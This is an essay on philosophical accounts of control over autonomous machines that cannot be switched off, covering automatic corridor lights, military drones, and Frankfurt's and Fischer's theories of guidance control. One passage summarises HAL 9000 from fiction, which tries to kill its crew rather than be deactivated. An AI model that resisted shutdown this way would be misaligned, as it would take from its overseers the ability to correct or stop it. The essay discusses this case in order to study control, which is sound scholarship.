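# Control over autonomous systems without an off switch: whether understanding and approval are enough

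## What is the difference between control and a sense of control?

Control over an autonomous system is the capacity of a person or group to make that system behave as they want. In this debate, an autonomous system is loosely defined as a machine that carries out a task without a person directing each step, such as a thermostat or a military drone that selects its own targets. Philosophers, engineers, psychologists and lawyers have all proposed accounts of what control over such machines requires. The hardest cases are machines that nobody can stop once they are running. In *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2014) used the example of lighting in a university corridor to argue that control does not always require an off switch, which many people would consider the bare minimum.

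A department's lights come on when someone walks through the door and go off some time after the last person leaves. There is no switch on the wall. The department chose the system at a meeting and could reverse the choice at another. The staff seem to have control of the lights, because the lights do what they wanted and they can get rid of the system. But a lecturer who wants the corridor dark for five minutes cannot turn the lights off, which suggests that the staff lack control. Whether they have it depends partly on what the words mean, so defining control, controlling and the sense of control separately resolves some of the disagreement.

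### Control, controlling and feeling in control

Control is a capacity, while controlling is the activity of monitoring and steering something. A person can have control without controlling, as an adult walking down a pavement has control over her steps without paying attention to them. The reverse is also possible. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio imagine a security guard who watches the entrance of a bank all night and learns in the morning that thieves came in from underneath, and they suggest that she was controlling without having any real control.

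They admit that the guard's case is open to argument, and I agree. She may have had excellent control over the entrance and none over the floor. The case shows that control is always over something in particular, and that a person can control one part of an arrangement without controlling the whole. The corridor is the reverse case, since nobody there can turn off a given lamp at a given moment, but the department can still decide what kind of lighting it has. The staff have handed the controlling to a sensor, and whether they have kept control is a separate question.

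A sense of control is a person's feeling or judgement that they are in control. Psychologists study a related experience, the sense of agency, which is the experience of causing one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. Both can be wrong in either direction. People sometimes feel that they caused something they did not, or that they had no part in something they did.

Suppose that a practical joker fits a dead switch beside the corridor door. A visitor presses it whenever she comes in, the lights come on each time, and she concludes that she is working them. Her mistake would show up only in a comparison that she never makes, between the entries on which she presses and those on which she does not:

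P(lights on | press) − P(lights on | no press) = 1 − 1 = 0

The difference measures how much pressing contributes, which here is nothing. Laboratory studies of this kind of judgement count the same four combinations of action or no action with outcome or no outcome, so the experimenter knows how much control a participant actually has. Almost nobody knows this outside the laboratory, which is why, according to *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control*, only laboratory studies have been able to show that people perceive control where there is none.

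A recent experiment shows how much a person's sense of control can differ from their actual control. Meier, Meine and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions*, gave 130 healthy young adults repeated electric shocks and bursts of noise. A shape then appeared on a screen, and the participant had to press one of three arrow keys. The researchers told all 130 that the correct key would end the shocks, but this was true for only 50 of them. The keys did nothing for the other 80. The researchers set the length of each of their trials to match the average in the first group, so that both groups suffered for about the same amount of time. After each of five blocks, the participants rated their control on a seven-point scale.

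A statistical model then sorted the participants by the course of their ratings into a low, a medium and a rising group. Of the 80 people whose keys were dead, 38 landed in the medium or the rising group. That is nearly half, though "medium" is some way short of a conviction of being in charge, and on average the people without control did give lower ratings than the people with it. The low group reported more helplessness than the other two, even after Meier and colleagues allowed for who had real control. (It also received slightly more of the shocks and noise than the medium group, by less than half a second per trial, which may account for a little of the difference.)

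Eight people in the low group did have working keys, but they pressed the correct key on only about a quarter of the trials. They had the means to stop the shocks but had not worked out how to use it, so their low ratings look fairly accurate, rather than like the opposite error of having control without a sense of it.

### Four things a user may have

Those eight participants had one part of control but lacked another, and the same can happen to anyone who lives with an automated system. Four parts of control matter for the corridor.

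- *A say in the adoption decision* is a part in the human procedure that introduced the system and could withdraw it, in this case the department meeting.
- *Knowledge of the mechanism* is knowing how the system itself arrives at what it does, well enough to predict it. A lecturer has it if she knows that the sensor responds to movement and that the lights go off after, say, ten minutes without any.
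- *Shut-down control* is a means of stopping the system while it runs, ordinarily an off switch.
- *Endorsement* is approving of the purposes that the system serves and being content with how it serves them.

Any of these can occur without the others. The electrician who installed the sensor knows how it works but has no vote. A caretaker with the key to the fuse box can turn off the corridor lights without knowing or caring how the sensor works. A visiting researcher who finds the lights convenient endorses them but has none of the others.

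Minnechaug Regional High School in Massachusetts kept some of these ingredients and lost others when its lighting system failed. The networked system dated from 2012, when the district rebuilt the school. According to the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Mitigating Risks from Smart Technology in School Buildings* (2023), malware corrupted the server in August 2021, the system went into its default mode, and the lights stayed on until February 2023. The school had no override switch, no administrative access to the server and no backup software to restore it. The system was too old for continued support, another company had bought the manufacturer, and supply problems delayed the new parts. Electricity and repairs cost the district up to $150,000.

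Anyone in the building could predict what the lights would do next, so the trouble wasn't ignorance, at least in the ordinary sense. The district also still had a say. It could decide to replace the system, and it did, but carrying out the decision took most of the 18 months. Endorsement was gone, because the system was meant to save energy and it was leaving the lights on. Some shut-down control remained, but it was inconvenient. NBC10 Boston's *The Lights Have Been On At a Massachusetts School* reported that teachers took bulbs out of classroom fixtures and staff cut some of the exterior lights at the breakers. That switched off a few of some 7,000 lights. Shut-down control and a say both come in degrees, and a say is worth less the longer a decision takes to change what the machine does.

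The first two ingredients are easy to confuse because the same phrase fits both. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio use "decision-making mechanism" to mean the department meeting, but a reader thinking of machines may well take it to mean the process inside the system that turns inputs into outputs. Access to the meeting raises doubts about power within an organisation, such as how quickly the meeting can act and whether one voter among thirty controls anything. Access to the process inside the machine raises doubts about whether understanding amounts to control at all, since an astronomer can predict an eclipse to the second and has no control over it. An argument for the first kind of access therefore does not support the second, and evidence that people understand a system does not show that they have any say over it.

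### Degrees and dimensions of control

The philosopher Sven Nyholm treats control as a matter of degree, whereas the question about the corridor had a yes-or-no answer. He also distinguishes direct from indirect control. A driver controls a car directly by turning the wheel, while a passenger controls it indirectly by giving instructions to an obliging chauffeur. People have direct control over raising an arm but only indirect control over a bad mood, which they may be able to shift with music or a run. Control can also be more or less robust, depending on the range of circumstances in which it survives. A skilled driver keeps control of the car in rain and when tired, while a poor one keeps it perhaps only on a dry afternoon.

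Nyholm then distinguishes five dimensions along which a person can have more or less control. If the corridor works as described above, the staff might score as follows.

| Dimension | The staff and their corridor lights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with one's values, wishes or instructions | The lights are on when someone needs them and otherwise off | High |
| Understanding | Anyone can learn the rule in a week, though few could repair the sensor | High |
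| Monitoring | People in the corridor can see the lights; at night nobody is there to look | Medium |
| Intervention | Walking in turns the lights on; nothing within reach turns them off | Low |
| Power to change or stop | The department can vote the system out, but nobody can stop it this evening | Medium |

This is a respectable amount of control, but nearly all of it is indirect, and it belongs mostly to the department rather than to any one lecturer. Nyholm allows for that, since different parties can hold different dimensions of control. How robust the control is depends on things the table leaves out. Before the malware arrived, the Minnechaug lights would also have scored well on fit. When it arrived, that score collapsed overnight, and the low score for intervention, which had caused the school no trouble for years, became the main problem.

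The list has no rule for combining the scores. Two people could agree on every row of the table and still disagree about whether the staff control the lights, because one thinks intervention is indispensable and the other thinks fit and a vote can make up for its absence. Most of the philosophical dispute about off switches is about how much weight to give each item on the list.

The last dimension also needs splitting. Nyholm groups together changing, updating, discontinuing and stopping a thing, which is reasonable for many purposes, but the corridor case depends on the difference between discontinuing the lights by a vote next month and stopping them now. The vote comes from having a say in the adoption decision, while stopping them now would require shut-down control. Fit and endorsement also differ, because endorsement is an attitude that somebody has to take, while fit is a relation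 between what the system does and what people want. Fit can therefore hold by luck, even when nobody has thought about the system.

### In, on and off the loop

Engineers and safety researchers describe a person's position in relation to the control loop, the cycle of sensing a machine's state, comparing it with a goal and making a correction. Barshi (2024), who studies pilots and air traffic controllers at NASA, explains the terms with everyday examples in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*. People are in the loop when they control the machine directly, like someone driving a manual car through rush-hour traffic. They are on the loop when they supervise and must be ready to step in, like a driver who has turned on cruise control and lane-keeping but watches the road with her hands on the wheel. They are out of the loop when they have no control of the machine, and perhaps no feedback from it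 either, like someone asleep upstairs while a coffee maker starts on its timer.

The sleeper could still come down and pull the plug. A stricter term, "off-the-loop", describes a system that no human can guide or override once it has started. The corridor lights come close to this, since people can override them only at the fuse box.

Whether the staff are in the loop, though, depends on which loop one means. *Principles into Practice*, a text on AI and military ethics, warns that talk of humans "in the loop" is ambiguous because the loop can be drawn narrowly or broadly. The narrow loop in the corridor runs from sensor to lamp in about a second, and the staff are outside it. They are part of a broader loop that runs from a meeting to an installation, through a winter in which they may or may not complain, and back to a meeting.

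Being on the loop is the most awkward of these positions, because a person can drop out of it without any change to the machine. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* lists some of the ways this happens: supervisors get bored, they assume that the system cannot fail, and events may move too fast for them to intervene. The car's design still makes the driver a supervisor after her attention has gone elsewhere. She formally has the power to intervene, and she may well feel that she has it.

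People rely on that feeling when they decide what to hand over and how closely to watch afterwards. Barshi mentions Tesla drivers who slept while the car kept its distance and its lane. Some may have nodded off, but any who chose to sleep were trusting their judgement of how much they could safely leave to the car. Barshi also recalls Korean Air Lines flight 007, which a Soviet fighter shot down in 1983 after it strayed off course. Part of the cause was probably that the pilots did not realise their autopilot was still holding a heading and had never switched to the planned route. They had the controls within reach the whole time but saw no reason to use them. The opposite mistake is less noticeable. A lecturer who is convinced that she has no control over the corridor lights will not bring them up at the next meeting, where she could have had them removed.

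## How can people control a machine they cannot switch off?

The lecturer who gives up on the corridor lights has forgotten that she has a vote. According to Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio, votes like hers keep the lights under the staff's control. In their chapter, which is mainly about robots, especially military ones, they challenge the common fear that people give up control of a task when they hand it to a machine. They argue that people need not fear a machine merely because they lack direct, conscious control of it, although they also describe cases in which people should keep such control.

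### The argument from skill

The argument begins with the human body and has five steps.

1. People who master a skill hand its details over to automatic processes. A good tennis player no longer has to look at her racket, and people type a familiar PIN without thinking about the digits.
2. Control is a capacity, so a person can have control of something without monitoring or steering it.
3. Handing over the activity of controlling therefore need not reduce a person's control, and it may increase it.
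4. This is true whether the activity goes to an unconscious process in the person's own body or to a machine.
5. People who hand a task to a machine therefore keep control, as long as they have overall control of the system that now does the task.

The tennis player can stop watching her racket because she has become good at tennis, and watching it would take attention she needs for the game. According to Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio, people normally give up direct control of a detail when, and because, they have improved their control of the whole practice. The philosopher Neil Levy holds that the kind of control needed for free action requires consciousness. In a discussion at the National Humanities Center (2010), his critics likewise pointed to skilled action as a case where nonconscious processes do better than conscious ones, and they suspected him of making his claim true by definition.

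A beginner at tennis is a better example of controlling without having control than the guard whose bank was robbed from below. She can concentrate hard on the ball and her arm and still be unable to place the shot, so she lacks control over the very thing she is monitoring.

The two philosophers make a weaker and a stronger claim about handing over an activity to a machine. The weaker claim, which is all their argument needs, is that handing it over need not reduce control. The stronger claim is that it may increase control, and their example is the corridor lights. A sensor turns off lights that people forget or can't be bothered to turn off, so the department has more control over its energy consumption than it had with a switch. This is plausible, but the control is now over the department's total consumption, and its members can no longer control whether a given lamp is on at a given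 moment. The gain also depends on how people behave, because automatic lighting can use more electricity than switches do if people who used to turn the lights off start leaving it to the sensor.

They also caution that a tennis player stops watching her racket because she has improved, while a department may automate its lights because of market pressure, whether or not the sensor does the job better. Handing a task to a machine is therefore weaker evidence of competence than handing it to habit.

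If people cannot switch a machine off, they depend on keeping overall control of it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) contains a similar idea, that control exists at different levels and that people who lose it at a lower level may still have it at a higher one. Governments and teachers, for example, can be in control without being able to physically intervene in what people do. It is harder to say what overall control of a machine consists of.

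### The meeting and the guest

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio give no general answer. They think that overall control takes different forms in different social and technological settings, and they allow that what counts as control may itself vary with the context. In the corridor, the crucial thing seems to them to be that the staff belong to a reversible decision-making mechanism, the department meeting. Belonging to a procedure like this gives the staff control, and they could even call a meeting solely to reverse the decision.

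Suppose that university administrators chose a department's automatic lights and nobody in the department could influence the choice. The staff then cannot claim to control the lights, even if they like automatic lighting or it serves their purposes. The two philosophers thus reject the idea that liking a system is enough for control, though other philosophers have described more demanding kinds of approval.

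The staff arguably have some control over the lights even without a switch that returns them to manual operation. If a guest visited the department and objected to the lights on reasonable grounds, perhaps because another system would use even less energy, the staff could hardly tell her that they had no control because the lights have no shut-down button. They would have to admit to "some form of control" and, if they accepted her reasons, offer to raise the matter at the next meeting.

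The reply suits the guest's complaint rather well because she objects to the choice of system, and a meeting is the right place to deal with that. The same offer would do little for a guest with a migraine who wanted the corridor dark for the next hour. The staff would have to tell her that they could do nothing today, and she could fairly conclude that they did not control the lights in the sense that mattered to her.

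In a footnote, Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio suggest that the intuition about the guest depends at least partly on the assumption that the system serves the purposes of everyone involved. The staff seem to have control without a shut-down button both because they have access to the decision and because they use the system and are happy with it. The two philosophers don't think this threatens their argument, but it leaves one case unsettled.

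| The staff's situation | A say in the decision | Content with the lights | Control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They voted for the lights and like them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Administrators imposed the lights and the staff like them | No | Yes | No |
| Administrators imposed the lights and the staff dislike them | No | No | No |
| They voted for the lights and have come to dislike them | Yes | No | Yes by the main text, doubtful by the footnote |

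In the last row the procedure is in place, so the staff have control according to the main text. But if the intuition rests partly on contentment, it should weaken when the staff hate the lighting and are waiting for the next meeting, which is also when they most need control. People who are happy with a machine rarely need to change what it does, so they rarely find out whether they can.

A sense of control may also influence the intuition. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who used a general-purpose AI agent, cites research by Adam and colleagues, who found that people felt more in control when they started the delegation than when the technology did. A department that chose its own lights may likewise feel more in control of them than one whose administrators chose them, even if both departments now have equally little power to change anything.

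### Why a vote is not enough for drones

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio leave open the possibility that control sometimes requires a shut-down button. They describe a political leader who had access to the decision to hand military tasks to autonomous drones but cannot shut the drones down. Although she approved their deployment and may be responsible for what they do, she does not control them, or at least no longer does.

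They can hold both views because they think a person can have either control or responsibility without the other. She may be responsible for something beyond her control if, for example, she had some control over earlier events that could reasonably have been expected to lead to it. She may also control something without being to blame for it, such as when she has a good justification for her actions.

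In *Drones and Responsibility*, Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci report the philosopher Robert Sparrow's argument that a commanding officer cannot be responsible for everything an autonomous machine does, because the officer's orders do not determine its actions. If Sparrow is right, a drone without a shut-down button could leave nobody in control of it or fully responsible for it.

The leader's case also raises a problem for the story about the guest. Like the staff, she could not tell a critic that the matter was out of her hands, since she could bring up the drones at the next cabinet meeting. So either she has some form of control over the drones, or the guest's story shows only that the staff are answerable for their lights, not that they control them. The most natural solution is to say that both the leader and the staff control which system they have, and that for lights this is nearly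 all the control anyone wants.

The two philosophers admit that exact criteria for control are difficult to establish, and they offer none to explain why understanding and approval should be enough for lights but not for drones. Three differences stand out: drones can do far more harm than lights, they can do it faster, and nobody can undo it.

The more harm a machine could do, the more reason people have to want control over it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends something similar for AI agents. They should carry out a task without interruption when it is uncritical or involves little uncertainty, and should require justification or manual intervention when uncertainty is higher or something unforeseen occurs. But how much control people need is a separate question from how much they have. Suppose a pension fund moves a little of its members' money each month by a fixed rule,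 and nobody can interrupt a transfer. A great deal is at stake, but trustees who meet every month and can change the rule seem to control the fund's investments fairly well. Now suppose an office has a machine with no stop button that collects any paper left in a tray at six o'clock and shreds it. A clerk who notices at one minute past six that she left a letter in the tray has no control over what happens to it, even though very little is at stake and even if she has voted for the machine many times.

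Speed and reversibility explain these two cases better. The trustees can act before much money has moved, and they can usually move it back. The clerk has only a few seconds to act, and nobody can restore the letter. This suggests that a vote gives people control over a machine only if they can use it before the machine does something they can neither accept nor undo. In the corridor, a month's delay wastes at most a month's electricity. Even the long delay at Minnechaug was a nuisance that money could fix, whereas an armed drone might kill someone between one meeting and the next.

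A decision can also be reversible when its effects are not. The reversibility that Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio require is the staff's ability to reverse the decision to have the lights. The leader may well be able to reverse her decision to use drones by ending the programme, but that would not bring back the people the drones have already killed.

The decision to delegate can become harder to reverse over time. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) warns that once AI has replaced human expertise, lost capability and sunk costs limit a government's ability to revoke the delegation. Outside vendors and standardised tools may limit its control from the start. A department could replace its sensors with switches fairly easily. But a ministry that has dismissed its experienced staff may be unable to do their work without the AI, even if it still has the authority to withdraw it.

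The stakes could still matter if the meaning of "control" varies with context, as the two philosophers suspect it might. People perhaps require more before they call something control when more is at stake, much as they want better evidence before they say they know that a gun is unloaded. That would explain why the same arrangement counts as control over lights but not over drones. Two people could then agree on everything the leader is able to do and still disagree about whether she has control.

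Another difference is that the lights follow one simple rule. The department knew what that rule would do when it voted for it, whereas the leader approved a machine that would select targets she could not foresee. Limits that people set in advance might narrow this gap. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) later offered a theory of control meant for such machines.

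### Are bodies and machines alike?

The most doubtful step in the argument is the one from a person's own body to a machine, and Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio raise objections to it themselves. One is that a drone can short-circuit and go off on its own, and nothing can go wrong inside a body in that way. Another is that people have an authority over their own bodies and minds that they do not have over any technology.

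In reply to the point about authority, they argue that nobody can draw a sharp line between the self and its technology. Their example is Neil Harbisson, an artist whose skull-mounted antenna turns colours into sounds. It would be hard to say which of his systems are internal and which are external, and harder still to explain why he should have a different kind of control over each.

They note that bodies malfunction too, perhaps less predictably than machines, since people designed the machines. People can also be as ignorant of their own minds as of a device. Freudian slips are an everyday example. In an experiment, the psychologist John Bargh and his colleagues reported that people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. Subjects in such experiments do not notice the influence or feel any less in control. Researchers have disputed whether these results can be repeated,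 so the two philosophers do not rely on them and say only what would follow if the results are sound.

These replies show that bodies can fail and that people can be wrong about themselves, but not that handing a task to habit is the same sort of arrangement as handing it to a machine. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio quote a passage in which the philosopher Gilbert Ryle contrasts people walking on a pavement by habit with a mountaineer who crosses icy rocks in the dark and in a high wind, thinking about what he is doing and testing as he goes. They use it to show that walking normally needs no attention. But the passage also suggests that a walker who comes to ice can start paying attention again. People keep this ability while they are not using it, which may be why they lose so little by leaving the details of a skill to habit. They have no comparable way to take back control from a machine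 without an off switch.

The two philosophers also consider the objection that people can't learn much about robots from something as simple as corridor lights. To see whether more complicated systems differ in an important way, they discuss the case of a man who killed someone in his sleep.

### The sleepwalker

In the early hours of 23 May 1987, a Canadian named Kenneth Parks got up from the couch where he had fallen asleep and drove 23 kilometres to his wife's parents' home. He choked his father-in-law unconscious and killed his mother-in-law with a knife. Then he drove to a police station and, very confused, told the officers he thought he had probably killed someone. The court acquitted him because he had been sleepwalking.

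When the case reached the Supreme Court of Canada, the judges had to decide why Parks's acts were involuntary. Spitz and Grant (1993) explain in *R. v. Parks* that he was entitled to an outright acquittal unless a disease of the mind was the cause, in which case he could plead only insanity. They thought the judgments did little to clarify how courts should tell the two kinds of cause apart.

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio use Parks to illustrate how badly things can go when a person loses direct conscious control of his actions. Their later paper, *Pushing the Margins of Responsibility* (Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci, 2017), disputes the usual legal view that he acted involuntarily. His drive had a goal and took skill, and he got through at least four sets of traffic lights. Levy attributes such behaviour to "action scripts", well-learned routines that may also let a waking driver change gear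 without thinking. A sleepwalker's automatism is global, whereas a waking driver's is local, covering one activity while she remains alert.

A waking driver can override her habits if a child runs into the road. Parks, who was sleepwalking, had the same habits, but Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci observe that he was not sensitive to many of the things that might have checked him, including moral reasons against what he was doing. That makes him a close human counterpart of an off-the-loop system, which nobody can stop. Levy thinks that sleepwalkers may become violent when something interrupts their routine and they take the interruption for a threat. If so, Parks's routines worked competently for 23 kilometres and failed at the first event they did not cover.

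The comparison with Parks also shows why the political leader is responsible. A drunk driver is to blame for the harm he does because he chose to drink and should have known the danger. The leader's position is similar because she approved the drones with a clear mind. Parks, however, could not have foreseen what he would do that night, so Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci give him only a "marginal" responsibility. In their view, blame and punishment would be wrong, but the victims' family may resent him to some extent, and he owes them more than regret.

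In their 2014 chapter, Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio name two situations in which direct conscious control is preferable.

- *Conflict with one's goals.* People have reason to think that the scripts guiding their less than fully conscious behaviour may be at odds with their general goals.
- *Takeover by others.* People have reason to fear that someone else may take control of their behaviour while they are not consciously in control, and turn it against their interests.

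They extend both worries to machines, with "due caution", though corridor lights seldom raise either. Their chapter opens with HAL 9000, the spaceship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, whose goals conflict with those of the humans aboard. HAL works perfectly until it malfunctions, and when the crew decide to deactivate it, it tries to kill them so that it can continue the mission in its own way. Takeover is a danger with any drone that an enemy could hack.

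Both conditions depend on what people have reason to believe, and that reason may come too late. Minnechaug's lights probably looked harmless until malware corrupted the server. If a machine has no off switch, people must judge the danger before they start it, because a vote may be their only way to act on what they learn afterwards. The conditions therefore give people a reason to fit switches even to machines they do not expect to have to stop. They also require some knowledge of how the machine works, since someone who does not know what rules it follows will struggle to judge whether they conflict with her goals.

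### The control paradox

Di Nucci later argued more strongly for the benefits of delegation in *Are drones out of control?*, a 2016 guest post for the ethics website GAEI. He claimed that people normally increase their control by delegating it, whether to a person or to a system. He gives the example of his bicycle, which is locked in the courtyard while he writes and is guarded better by the lock than it would be by him. He compares this with what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls choosing not to choose, where people let experts, friends and relatives make choices for them and are often better off.

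Di Nucci applies the same reasoning to drones, arguing that armed forces will normally keep control over them and will gain control over the mission as a whole. He objects to drones on political grounds. Because they are supposedly safe and precise, they make targeted killing more acceptable, so governments kill people they would otherwise have left alone. The Obama administration counted between 2,372 and 2,581 enemy combatants and between 64 and 116 civilians killed in strikes from 2009 to 2015, some of them manned. Other estimates put the civilian deaths as high as 800.

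This may be consistent with the limit that he and Santoni de Sio had set two years earlier, although it looks like a retreat from it. The drones in those strikes had remote pilots who could break off an attack, whereas the leader in the chapter could not stop hers, and the word "normally" leaves room for exceptions. The bicycle lock is also an easier case than the corridor lights, because its owner has the key. People can gain control by handing over a task they can take back whenever they like, but it is less clear that they gain any when they cannot take it back.

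The puzzle gets its name from Di Nucci's *The Control Paradox* (2020). People often introduce new technology to improve their control over a task, then fear that the same technology is taking control away from them. Given the distinction between control and controlling, this may be because they gain the capacity to control the task, give up the activity of controlling it, and notice mainly what they have given up. The book goes beyond lights and drones to discuss self-driving cars, medical algorithms, smartphones and football's video assistant referees.

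Di Nucci also applies this idea to politics. Voters delegate power to representatives in order to be governed better, but many then feel powerless. He thinks this lack of direct control could be one of the motives behind populism, and that a better understanding of delegation might help. An elected government is like the corridor lights because voters can remove it at the next election but can do little to stop it before then. However, a citizen has one vote among millions, compared with a lecturer's one among perhaps thirty. The electorate may control its government much as the department controls its lights, but a single voter who feels she has no control is probably right.

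## Is approving of a machine the same as controlling it?

A voter whose party has just won an election may feel more in control than one whose party lost, although each has one vote. People easily overlook how little power they have when things go their way, and the same could be true of a contented user of automatic lights. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio deny that liking the lights can replace a say in choosing them. Their footnote leaves some room for contentment, but they say little about what it contributes. Philosophers who write about free will and political freedom have given much more thought to people who are pleased with something they could not have changed.

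### Locke's locked room

In *Of Power*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke imagined a man who is carried, fast asleep, into a room and locked in with someone he has longed to see. He wakes and stays because he is glad of the company. Locke thinks nobody will doubt that the man stays voluntarily. But he is not free, because Locke defines liberty as the power to do a thing or not do it, whichever one prefers, and the man could not leave if he wanted to.

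A lecturer whose university has imposed automatic lights on her is in much the same position. The lights come on when she walks in, and she is pleased that they do. What she gets matches what she wants, but it does not depend on what she wants. While she is in the corridor, there are two possibilities:

She wants the lights on → they are on.
She wants the lights off → they are on.

Her contentment is evidence only about the first line. If she controlled the lights, the second line would have to end in "off". The same comparison would have exposed the practical joker's dead switch, except that here we vary what she wants instead of whether the switch is pressed.

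Adding knowledge to approval does not obviously produce control. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke On Freedom* points out, Locke's man neither knows nor believes that he is unable to leave. Suppose he tries the handle, finds the door locked and goes back to his friend as happy as before. He now both knows his situation and endorses it, but he still cannot leave.

The same notes discuss the philosopher Matthew Stuart's worry that it makes little sense to will oneself to refrain from something one believes to be impossible. Nobody can decide not to jump over a house, for example. If Stuart is right, a man who thinks the door is open can decide to stay, but once he knows it is locked, he can only be glad that he is staying. Locke allows that people can prefer a state they are unable to change, but he distinguishes preferring from willing, since a man might prefer flying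 to walking and never will himself to fly. Similarly, a lecturer who knows that she cannot override the lights can approve of them, but she can hardly decide to leave them on.

Her knowledge does give her more control over her own day. Someone who knows when the sun rises can buy thick curtains, and someone who knows that a corridor will be bright can show her slides elsewhere. Both have some control over how the light affects them, but they don't control the light itself.

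### Two drivers

The best case for control without intervention comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), he described a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he never touches the wheel or the brake. Frankfurt thought the driver was still guiding the car's movement, because the driver "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and could have done so more or less effectively.

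The example belongs to Frankfurt's theory of what makes a bodily movement an action. He looked at whether the person is guiding the movement while it happens, whereas many philosophers look at the mental states that cause it. He understood guidance as a readiness to correct the movement if something pushes it off course, so a person can be guiding a movement without making any corrections.

The driver's contentment explains why he does nothing, but he also has a working steering wheel. In *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, Di Nucci argues that guidance requires the ability to intervene, even if the person never does. If someone had cut the brake lines and jammed the wheel while the driver was admiring the view, he would have been just as content, but he would not have controlled the car.

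The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give an example in which the driver lacks even that ability. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they describe a learner who turns right in a car with dual controls. The instructor is happy with the turn and does nothing, but if the learner had started to go any other way, the instructor would have used his own controls to send the car to the right. Fischer's *Precis of My Way* (2010) gives a version without an instructor. He turns the wheel to the right and the car goes right, exactly as a working car would. Unknown to him, the steering is broken, and the car would have veered right whatever he had done.

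Fischer uses these cases to separate two kinds of control. A driver has *guidance control* when he actually guides the car, and *regulative control* when he also has the power to guide it differently. An ordinary driver has both. The learner and the driver with the broken steering have only guidance control, and Fischer compares them to the man in Locke's room.

Fischer draws the distinction to work out what moral responsibility requires. According to a traditional principle, people are responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt attacked this principle in 1969 with a story about a man called Jones. Fischer (1999) sets the story in a voting booth in *Responsibility and Self-Expression*. A neurosurgeon has secretly put a device in Jones's brain. If Jones is about to choose Bush, the device will detect this from a pattern in his brain and make him choose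 and vote for Gore. Jones chooses Gore after serious reflection, so the device only monitors him. Fischer concludes that Jones is responsible for his vote although he could not have voted for anyone else.

Critics have looked for an alternative that Jones still had. He could have shown the other brain pattern, but Fischer thinks this "flicker of freedom" is far too slight a basis for responsibility, because the pattern is involuntary and the device would have produced everything after it. Keith Wyma argues for a more substantial alternative, using his memory of learning to ride a bicycle. His father ran beside him with his hands ready but not holding him up. Wyma couldn't have fallen, but he could have wobbled badly enough for his father to steady him. He thinks the ride was his own achievement because he could have faltered and did not. In Jones's case, the corresponding alternative would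 be to set off the device and so escape responsibility for the vote. Fischer replies that Jones would be escaping it by accident, so this alternative is no better a basis for responsibility than the flicker.

### What the user does not do

Whoever is right about Jones, he did cast a vote, just as the boy pedalled and the learner turned the wheel. Their cases therefore differ from that of someone who only approves of what an automatic system does. Frankfurt's driver isn't doing anything, but he could steer. The learner is steering, even though she can't make the car go anywhere else. A lecturer under imposed lights doesn't work them and couldn't, so neither example supports the idea that she controls them. A defender of control through approval needs a case in which someone does nothing, couldn't do anything and is still in control. Frankfurt and Fischer don't supply one, and it is hard to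 imagine one.

Di Nucci's own views on Frankfurt make the defender's task harder. He argues that the story about Jones is incompatible with Frankfurt's account of guidance. In Frankfurt's original story, a man named Black stands ready to manipulate Jones's brain. If Black stepped in, Jones would be unable to prevent, adjust or inhibit what his body did. On Frankfurt's account, the result would be Black's action, with Jones as his instrument, "rather like the policeman uses the baton". So Jones would not have performed the same action if Black had stepped in, and Di Nucci concludes that the case fails as a counterexample to the traditional principle.

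His test for Jones is whether Jones could prevent, adjust or inhibit what happens. The staff in the corridor cannot do any of that to the lights on a given evening, but Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio still credit them with control. The two positions are compatible if a vote at the next meeting counts as a slow way of adjusting the lights, or if guiding one's own body requires more than controlling a machine does. Neither explanation shows that someone has control over the lights if her only connection with them is that she likes them.

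Fischer and Ravizza do give an attitude some part in control. In their full account, a person has guidance control over an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is her own. A process responds to reasons if the person would generally act differently when she had good reason to. Fischer adds the second condition because hypnosis or secret brain stimulation might make someone respond to reasons quite well without the responses being hers. Ovenden explains in *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* that a process becomes a person's own when she takes a certain attitude towards processes of that kind and sees herself as the agent of what they produce. Fischer and Ravizza call this "taking responsibility".

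This is probably the closest a major theory of control comes to including endorsement, but taking responsibility for a process is different from approving of it. A man can regard his outbursts of temper as his own doing and wish he didn't have them, and a lecturer can be delighted with the lights without thinking that she turns them on. Taking responsibility is also only one of the theory's two conditions, and it cannot make up for a process that ignores the person's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven later adapted both conditions to machines, which is a more promising approach than relying on people's contentment with them.

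Fischer also has a deeper reason for thinking that regulative control is unnecessary, and a defender might borrow it. He thinks people value responsible action as a kind of self-expression, whereas those who insist on alternatives, he suggests, assume that what matters is making a difference to the world. A department that chooses efficient lighting because it cares about energy expresses something, even if the university would have installed the same lights anyway. This is a good argument for giving weight to the choice, but it gives much less support to approval by itself, because a lecturer who merely likes the lights has not done anything that could express her liking.

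### Three arguments against

In *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will, Daniel Dennett says roughly that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants B to be in. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) has a similar definition, in which A controls B if A can influence B so as to reach the states A desires. By Dennett's definition, someone who controls a machine can put it into any of its normal states she might come to want, so a single match between what she wants and what it does is not enough for control.

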